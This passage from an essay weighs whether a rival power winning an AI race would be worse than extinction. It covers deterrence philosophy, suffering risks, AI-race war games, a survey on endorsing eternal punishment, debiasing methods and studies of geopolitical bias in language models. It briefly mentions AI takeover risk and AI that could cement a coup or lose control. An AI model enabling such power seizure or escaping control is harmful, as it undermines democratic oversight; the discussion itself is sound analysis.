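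But machines that obey whoever is in charge don't prevent that person from changing course. Khrushchev ended Stalin's mass terror and Gorbachev allowed contested elections while leading the Soviet Union. An obedient army would have helped either man overrule his opponents. To prevent reform as well, a dictator would have to bind all his successors, perhaps with machines that stopped anyone from altering the system. This might be possible, but it requires much more than excellent surveillance.

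Even a small annual chance of reform becomes a near certainty over a long enough period. If a world regime had a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year, it would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. If humanity could otherwise survive for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species, a regime that lasted 10,000 years would take up only 1 percent of that time. For a regime to have a 37 percent chance of lasting the whole million years, its chance of ending each year would have to be about one in a million. A defender of the premise can reply that AI would make the annual chance practically zero, but the case then depends on a forecast far more precise than anyone has ever made about a government.

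Katzke and Futerman have another answer. They agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia if the United States remained a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would. A system that could defeat every foreign army would also give whoever controlled it an overwhelming advantage over everyone else at home, making a successful coup far more likely. The system might be controlled by one company, one project leader, or part of the national security establishment. Secrecy and haste would increase the danger, because the public would have no say in how the system worked or whom it obeyed.

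This is a serious problem for Hook's argument. He trusted the West because its citizens could remove evils by giving or withdrawing their consent. A leader with an army of machines wouldn't need their consent, so the race could destroy the advantage that was supposed to justify it. Katzke and Futerman don't show that this would happen. A government might divide control of the system among courts, legislators and the military, or build it to refuse unconstitutional orders, as soldiers should. But a defender who expects superintelligence to make dictatorship permanent in China has to explain what would stop it from doing the same in America.

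### Futures with more suffering than good

Some futures would be worse than extinction, such as one in which billions of people suffered terribly for thousands of years with little good to offset it. Some researchers call risks of suffering on an enormous scale "s-risks". Anyone who thinks that a life can be worse than no life should accept that such futures are possible. That includes McMahan, whose argument begins from that belief.

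Hook pointed out that some of his opponents contradicted themselves. They sometimes said that life under any conditions was better than non-existence, but they also warned that the survivors of a nuclear war would "envy the dead". If life after a nuclear war could be worse than death, then life under a tyrant could be too.

A defender needn't show that every life under the rival would be like this. Suppose the regime rules ten billion people. Nine billion have lives worth 1 each, and the regime tortures the other billion, whose lives are worth −10 each. The total is −1 billion, even though nine people in ten are glad to be alive. Philosophers disagree about whether we can add up goods and harms to different people this way, but someone who thinks we can could argue for the premise without claiming that the rival's loyal citizens are miserable.

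McMahan's argument would then work in reverse. If it is good to create people whose lives are worth living, it is bad to create people whose lives are not, and a regime that kept creating such people could be worse than extinction. Parfit's point would no longer be a defence of the regime, because its victims could say that existence itself had harmed them.

Showing that a particular rival would create such a world is difficult. Crimes against a minority, even on a huge scale, don't establish that suffering would outweigh everything good in everyone's lives. Perfect control wouldn't necessarily make a ruler crueller, either. Dictators have often used terror to get obedience, which a ruler with perfect surveillance and robot soldiers could get without it. But some regimes have tortured and murdered people out of hatred, and a secure ruler who felt the same hatred would have nothing to stop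 him. The defender therefore needs evidence of what the rival wants to do with its enemies once it no longer has to fear them, which is harder to find than evidence of repression.

The argument can also apply to one's own side. Some philosophers think we have strong reasons not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. On that view, future happiness can't make up for future misery. Any long future will contain some miserable lives, so even a free one could be worse than extinction. A similar problem arises for anyone who counts the suffering of farmed animals, which democracies raise in enormous numbers. These views might support the claim that the rival's victory would be worse than extinction, but they wouldn't give anyone a reason to risk extinction to secure their own side's victory.

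### Deterrence without the premise

The philosopher Gregory Kavka showed that someone could defend nuclear weapons without thinking it better to be dead than Red, though people often suppose otherwise. In his principal example in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), a nation believes that only the threat of retaliation will prevent its rival from attacking it, or from using nuclear blackmail to dominate the world. The nation also knows that retaliating after an attack would be wrong, because although it would punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the world afterwards, it would kill many millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race.

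So Kavka's nation decides that preventing world domination is not worth those deaths and that danger, which is nearly the opposite of the premise. But Kavka argues that it may still be right for the nation to intend to retaliate, if the intention is probably necessary to prevent the attack, will very probably succeed, and prevents enormous harm. This is paradoxical, because it means that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Kavka added that a fully rational and moral person could not form this intention, because such a person can't intend to do what they know they should not do.

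Kenny accepted the ordinary principle that if an act is wrong, so is intending to do it, and Kavka challenged that principle. But their dispute is about threats, and neither had to believe that Soviet rule would be worse than extinction.

Kavka's defence of threats is little help to someone who wants to race. If a nuclear threat works, nobody carries it out. A country that wins an AI race still has to switch on the system it has built, and if it has misjudged the system's safety, everyone may die.

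Another of Kavka's arguments is more useful to the racer. McMahan quotes his Disaster Avoidance Principle, which is for people who can rank possible disasters by how bad and how likely they are but have no reliable numbers. Under this principle, they should choose the option least likely to lead to any disaster. Kavka thought this favoured deterrence over disarmament, even though deterrence made the worse disaster, nuclear war, more likely.

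McMahan replied that the principle might not favour deterrence at all. Kavka assumed that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament. That isn't enough to settle which policy is safer overall, because each policy also carries some risk of the other disaster. With illustrative numbers, the same assumption can lead to opposite results:

| | Chance of nuclear war | Chance of Soviet domination | Chance of either disaster |
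|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A: deterrence** | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| **Case A: disarmament** | 1% | 15% | 16% |
| **Case B: deterrence** | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| **Case B: disarmament** | 1% | 11% | 12% |

In both cases, war under deterrence (10 percent) is less likely than domination under disarmament, and the four risks rank in the same order. But deterrence is safer overall in Case A, and disarmament in Case B. Someone who can only rank the risks can't tell which case they are in.

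Even in Case A, the principle leaves out how much worse one disaster is than the other. Suppose Soviet domination is a third as bad as nuclear war. If each percentage point of risk of nuclear war counts as one unit of expected harm, the total is about 10.7 under deterrence and 6 under disarmament, so disarmament is clearly better. Kavka could answer that nobody knows the figure is a third, but people can know that one loss is far greater than another without having exact numbers. This matters most when the worse disaster is extinction, because people can recover from almost anything else.

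If a government applied Kavka's principle to an AI race, it would race whenever doing so reduced the chance of defeat by more than it raised the chance of extinction. It would then be acting as if the two were equally bad, even though it thought extinction was worse.

### What a real difference would have to show

To answer the symmetry objection, a defender of the premise has to show on impartial grounds that the rival's victory would be worse than extinction and that their own side's victory would be better. It isn't enough to show that one country is freer or less cruel today.

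The comparison also has to be between the two powers as they would be after winning. Hook could point to elections, courts and a free press, but a defender of the premise today needs reasons to think these would survive once a few people controlled a superintelligence. Likewise, the rival's present prisons and censors are evidence of how it would rule, but it might become better or worse once it had no enemies to fear.

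A defender who is unsure about the rival can still appeal to the chance of a horrific future, but has to say how large that chance is. On a scale of badness where a free future is 0 and extinction is 1, suppose a rival's victory would be 0.1 if its rule ended fairly soon, 0.6 if it were permanent but life remained worth living, and 3 if it were permanent and full of suffering. If the chances are 50, 40 and 10 percent, the average is 0.59, so extinction is worse. If the first two chances stay in the same proportion, the average passes 1 only when the chance of the horrific future is above about 25 percent. Someone could choose more extreme numbers, but would have to justify them.

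Finally, the evidence must be of a kind that could have counted against the defender. A Soviet official could also have pointed to real American wrongs, predicted that capitalism would make them permanent, and concluded that he was the exception. The difference between the two cases answers the symmetry objection only if someone with no stake in either victory can examine both and see why one succeeds and the other fails.

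## Attempts to compare the outcomes impartially

People with no stake in either victory are hard to find, since everyone would have to live with the winner. But some people who favor one side have tried to judge impartially how bad the other side's victory would be. None of those discussed here concluded that it would be worse than extinction, though none set out to test exactly that claim.

### Forty-three war games

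Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators learned from running the exercise 43 times between September 2020 and July 2024.

A typical game had eight to twelve players in four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covered two years. Teams chose up to two policy actions and divided their research effort among AI projects, without knowing what the others had chosen. A facilitator then decided what happened, partly by judgement and partly by rolling dice. If a team built the most advanced AI in the game, another roll settled whether it was safe. Each team had its own ways of winning, but in some outcomes everybody lost.

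In the games, teams playing companies lectured governments about safety and then cut corners near the end. No team delayed its final system over safety worries, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. These players had been Chinese or American officials for only an afternoon, yet they were willing to risk a war to avoid losing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues fear that a real runner-up would feel justified in attacking too, because without a treaty protecting its autonomy it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence.

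The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and call themselves strongly committed to Western values, but over the years they became "more accepting of the notion of China 'winning' an AI race", especially under an agreement that preserved the autonomy of Western states. They wrote that it would be far better for the West to lose but keep its autonomy and values than for there to be a global or existential catastrophe.

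This is a mild kind of defeat. The premise is about a rival that controls the whole world, which it doesn't if the West keeps its autonomy, so someone who believes the premise could still agree with the facilitators. Their more useful suggestion is that governments could make defeat less terrible by agreeing on terms before anyone wins. Suppose defeat would be 1.2 times as bad as extinction without an agreement, and 0.3 times as bad under an agreement that the winner keeps. If the winner has a 60 percent chance of keeping it, defeat is on average 0.66 times as bad as extinction. Defeat is worse than extinction on average only if that chance is below about 22 percent.

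It might well be that low. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that to stop China from breaking its promise after winning, both sides would have to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves and let outsiders check their most sensitive security projects. That would take more cooperation than rivals have ever achieved.

The facilitators may have corrected a bias, or they may have absorbed the assumptions of the game, since some of what they saw came from its rules. They observed that AI was often about as safe as players could make it in the games that China won. They credit this partly to how easily the Chinese government could take over its companies, but they had created that advantage themselves by making the American government pass extra checks before it could do the same.

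The players' ideas about China were also mostly Western. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Players from Europe and America were more comfortable playing Western leaders, and even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The responsible Chinese leadership in these games may reflect the thinking of graduate students in England more than that of leaders in Beijing. The facilitators also designed the game, compared notes between sessions and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge all of these as sources of bias.

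On the other hand, their views moved against their declared loyalties, so this isn't the usual kind of self-serving judgement. They do study catastrophic risks for a living, though, which gives them a professional reason to dread catastrophe more than defeat. They had spent almost 200 hours watching what happens when neither side will accept losing, which is a reasonable way to learn how dangerous that attitude is. But they couldn't learn from this what life would be like after a Chinese victory, because the games ended at about the point where someone won.

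A better test would have players rank the outcomes before and after the game, assign them to countries at random, and include players in Beijing. In half the games, the two governments could also swap rules and starting positions. If players came to accept a Chinese victory only when the rules made China the safer developer, the rules would explain the change.

### Two essays by people who distrusted themselves

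OscarD (2025) begins *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* by questioning whether a preference for an American lead over the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) is "just selfish and downstream of my personal circumstances". OscarD is not American, but has many more friends in the United States than in China and sees Australia as culturally closer to America.

In the essay, OscarD considers whether the usual reasons for dreading Chinese rule would still matter in the very long run. Repression might ease, because a government that nobody can overthrow has less to fear from protest, although OscarD admits that secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed. Central planning might work better with superintelligent AI. Persecuted minorities would make up a tiny share of future people, because the state would have assimilated them or left them out of its expansion into space. This last argument is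 uncomfortable because it gives persecution less weight the more completely it succeeds. OscarD tentatively expects average welfare to be fairly high, but adds that the outcome looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake.

OscarD still prefers an American lead. The author thinks that most recent moral progress, such as greater concern for women, ethnic minorities and animals, began in the West, and that a Chinese-led future would probably miss out on more of it. The author also expects a leading Chinese project to put less effort into preventing an AI takeover.

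A future with fairly high welfare is better than no future, so OscarD's view is incompatible with the premise. But hope for an excellent future can still produce high enmity, much as fear of a dreadful one can, because the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could, according to the essay, be astronomical. Suppose an excellent future is worth 100, a pretty good one 1 and extinction 0. If an American victory has a 10 percent chance of leading to the excellent future and a Chinese victory has a 2 percent chance, and both otherwise lead to the pretty good one, the victories are worth 10.9 and about 3. That gives an enmity of about 0.73, which is high enough to make both states race in the earlier worked example, even though everyone would live well under either winner.

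In June 2026, a writer from a country allied to the United States asked whether a Chinese win would really be much worse, and came away far more ambivalent. The writer had at first firmly opposed a Chinese lead, but distrusted that reaction as the product of a Western upbringing. A remark by Victor Shih, an expert on Chinese politics, changed the writer's view. It suggested that a party obsessed with keeping power would treat an uncontrolled AI as a rival and suppress it, so the party's worst trait might make it safer. The writer also cited China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips and Chinese court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI as signs that Beijing will slow down for other priorities.

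The essay also raises the obvious objection that officials in authoritarian states often hide problems, as at Chernobyl, because reporting them is dangerous. It doesn't settle whether Chinese officials would suppress a dangerous AI or conceal it.

The two writers partly disagree because they asked different questions. OscarD focused mostly on what a victorious China would do with an AI it controlled, while the later writer paid more attention to who would be more likely to lose control. The later writer says little about permanent Chinese rule. When a reader objected that the party could use AI to enforce loyalty, the writer replied that an earlier draft had extrapolated from the persecution of the Uyghurs, but that it was too hard to tell reasonable extrapolations from unreasonable ones. Anyone judging the premise still has to make that extrapolation.

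Neither conclusion depends on the premise that a rival's victory would be worse than extinction. OscarD wants America to lead without thinking that a Chinese lead would be that bad, and the later writer, as a citizen of an American ally, would probably still be happier if America won.

### How many people want a hell

One reader of OscarD's essay argued that the West also has more of the moral views OscarD would most dislike, including the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. David Althaus replied with a survey in which more Chinese respondents than Americans consistently endorsed creating such punishment, about 16 to 19 percent compared with about 10 to 14 percent.

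The survey comes from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay by Althaus, Clare Harris and others. It matters because the best argument for the premise rests on the possibility of futures full of deliberate suffering, which would be more likely if the winners thought suffering was deserved. The researchers asked people in six countries whether they agreed with three statements about extreme punishment that lasts forever. They counted those who agreed only if they also answered "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved to suffer it forever.

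| Statement | United States, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| We should have a system like this | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create a system like this if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Another reader found a table that seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents believed at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. Althaus explained that the table included almost everyone who had answered, even those who had done so carelessly. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed had passed the checks for attention, honesty and consistency. Among the Chinese respondents who passed, a quarter thought at least 10 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain, which is much lower but still alarming.

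The reader then suggested that the Chinese answers might still be less reliable after the checks, but carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Someone answering at random would fit the researchers' strict definition only about 4 percent of the time, so random answers would lower the Chinese figure. People who always picked the most extreme option would raise it, but one check removed many of them because they would have said both that everyone deserved an extremely happy life and that everyone deserved endless pain.

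Recruitment is a bigger problem. The researchers recruited their main American and British respondents through the online platform Prolific, and those in the other four countries through another, Positly. Among Americans, 39 percent of those on Prolific were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14 percent of those on Positly. Part of the gap between Americans and Chinese may therefore come from differences between the platforms' users. The statements were also translated, and the researchers suspect that some hurried respondents were only expressing their dislike of evil people.

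Even a perfect survey would leave much of the comparison unsettled. A difference of about five percentage points between two populations is weak evidence about the handful of people who would control a superintelligence. At least one American in ten also gave the wrong answer.

### Swapping names and considering the opposite

In the lawsuit experiments described earlier, warning people about bias did not reduce it, but making them list the weaknesses of their own case reduced it greatly. Similarly, in 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment research on whether it deters murder. Asking them to be as fair as possible made no difference, but they became noticeably fairer when asked whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

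This technique works against selective reading of evidence. An official who treats Chinese surveillance as proof of what China would do with the world could ask what they would conclude from the same surveillance if it were American. But people can only consider the arguments they know, and someone who knows little about China will think of weak ones.

Swapping the countries' names can also test whether a standard is impartial. OscarD counts it in America's favour that the author's own schools of ethics are more prominent in the West. If a party theorist in Beijing said that China should lead because his favourite philosophers were Chinese, few Westerners would be persuaded. The criterion may still be right, but it needs a defence that doesn't depend on who is using it. The studies of double standards showed that swapping names goes too far if it also hides the countries' records, so a fair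 description has to omit the names but keep the records.

### Choosing without knowing who you are

The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they would be in it. The economist John Harsanyi had suggested a similar test, in which the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. Someone applying Harsanyi's test to the world's present population would have about one chance in 24 of being American and one in six of being Chinese, so national loyalty would be a poor guide to the choice.

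Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman tested the idea in 2019 and found that people were more willing to choose the option that saved the most lives after imagining they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by the dilemma. So the veil changes judgements at least about hospitals and runaway trolleys, but the experiments didn't include choices between rival countries.

The veil hides the chooser's nationality, but it is especially hard to apply to extinction because someone has to decide who is behind it. If only people alive today are, extinction means an early death for all of them, and most would probably risk living under the rival instead. If everyone who would ever live under the rival is included, choosing extinction means that most of them never exist, and the chooser has to decide whether that is a loss. Even behind the same veil, Rawls and Harsanyi would treat a small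 chance of a terrible life differently, since Harsanyi averaged over everyone's prospects while Rawls gave priority to the worst off.

### Judges from other countries

Changes in cricket umpiring created a natural experiment on neutral judges. International matches used to have two umpires from the home country, then had one neutral umpire, and later two. Abhinav Sacheti and colleagues (2015) studied 1,000 matches and found that home umpires had favoured the home side in a common kind of dismissal, and that the advantage disappeared with two neutral umpires.

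Neutrality is harder to find in world politics. Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo (2005) found that judges on the International Court of Justice voted for their own country about 90 percent of the time. When their country wasn't involved, they tended to favour countries that resembled it in wealth and political system. So an Australian or a Dane is not a neutral judge between the United States and China, and OscarD was right to be suspicious.

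Outsiders do not necessarily agree either. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a question posted on LessWrong by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each government's AI. One person who replied preferred China, because sharing wealth fairly seemed at least a hundred times as important as free speech. Others preferred America for its courts, its free press and its elections, which would give voters a few chances to change direction before the future was settled. One of them added that people very rarely face a choice between AGI in America and AGI in China, and that a more accurate, though still simplified, choice is between China building AGI six to twelve months after America and building it three to six months after.

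Such a panel should also include people who have lived under the rival's rule, though exiles are more likely than those who stayed to have hated the regime. Kenny's question about what the Poles wanted is still a good one.

### Fixing the criteria first

People often choose their standards after seeing which ones favour their side. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen showed this in 2005 by asking people to choose a police chief. Participants rated education as more important when the male candidate was better educated than when he had more experience on the street. This discrimination in favour of the man disappeared among people who committed to their criteria before seeing the candidates.

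Someone comparing two powers could likewise settle the criteria in advance, but would still have to choose them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, for example, compares regimes by counting deaths from mass violence since 1800. Totalitarian regimes caused about 60 percent of them and democracies less than 3 percent. That is strong evidence against totalitarian government. But the count starts too late to include most deaths in the Atlantic slave trade, and it leaves out accidental famines, including those in British India.

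The researchers made these choices because they wanted to know what rulers do on purpose, since a ruler with advanced AI could prevent most accidental deaths. Althaus said that adding famines wouldn't change the result much, partly because the count would then also include Mao's Great Leap Forward. He may be right, but a Chinese historian and a British one would probably have picked different starting dates, and they should agree on one before anyone counts the deaths.

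Such people could work together in an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study that both accept as fair. This removes the advantage each side gets from choosing its own test, but it doesn't reliably produce agreement. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on a project that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The project helped locate the disagreement, much of which concerned developments too far off to check soon. American and Chinese analysts who argued over the premise would probably also locate their disagreement without resolving it, if their governments let them speak freely.

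### Language models as judges

Asking an AI model doesn't reliably avoid these problems, even though it isn't a citizen of any country. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models neutral descriptions of historical events along with contrasting American, British, Soviet and Chinese accounts. The models favoured particular countries' accounts, and simple instructions to be unbiased helped only a little, much as with human beings. When the researchers swapped the countries' labels, the models sometimes identified the inconsistency and sometimes became more biased.

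Some apparent bias in language models is only a habit of agreeing with whatever the user suggests. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this effect by pairing each statement about disputes between the United States and China with its reverse. A model that agreed with both scored as neutral. Across 19,712 answers, the developer's country, the language of the question and the topic influenced the results about equally. Every model, including those built in America, leaned further towards China in Mandarin. An American and a Chinese official could therefore ask the same model the same question in their own languages and both come away more confident.

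Developers have since replaced many of the models from these studies, and newer ones may have different biases. Someone would have to test them in both languages before relying on them. Even a perfectly balanced score would show only that a model treats the two countries alike, whether or not they are. The models were also trained on what people wrote about their enemies, and the companies that build them have a stake in the race.

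### What would still be in dispute

Suppose a panel used all these methods and agreed that people under the rival would be healthy, comfortable and permanently unfree, and that the state would torture nobody. A member who cares only about welfare would rank this far above extinction. One who agreed with Jaspers that freedom makes life worth living might see little difference between this world and extinction. A third might share OscarD's view that such a world would be good but would waste most of the future's potential. All three could hold these views without favouring a country, so no method for removing bias would resolve their disagreement.

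The panel would be unlikely to agree on that forecast anyway, because nobody has seen a permanent world government. Its members could at least test themselves on smaller predictions, such as how a government will treat a territory once its control is secure. Analysts who foresaw how quickly Beijing would dismantle Hong Kong's political opposition after 2019 deserve more trust about Chinese rule than those who didn't. But Hong Kong is one city, and Beijing still had to consider how other countries would react, which a world government would not.
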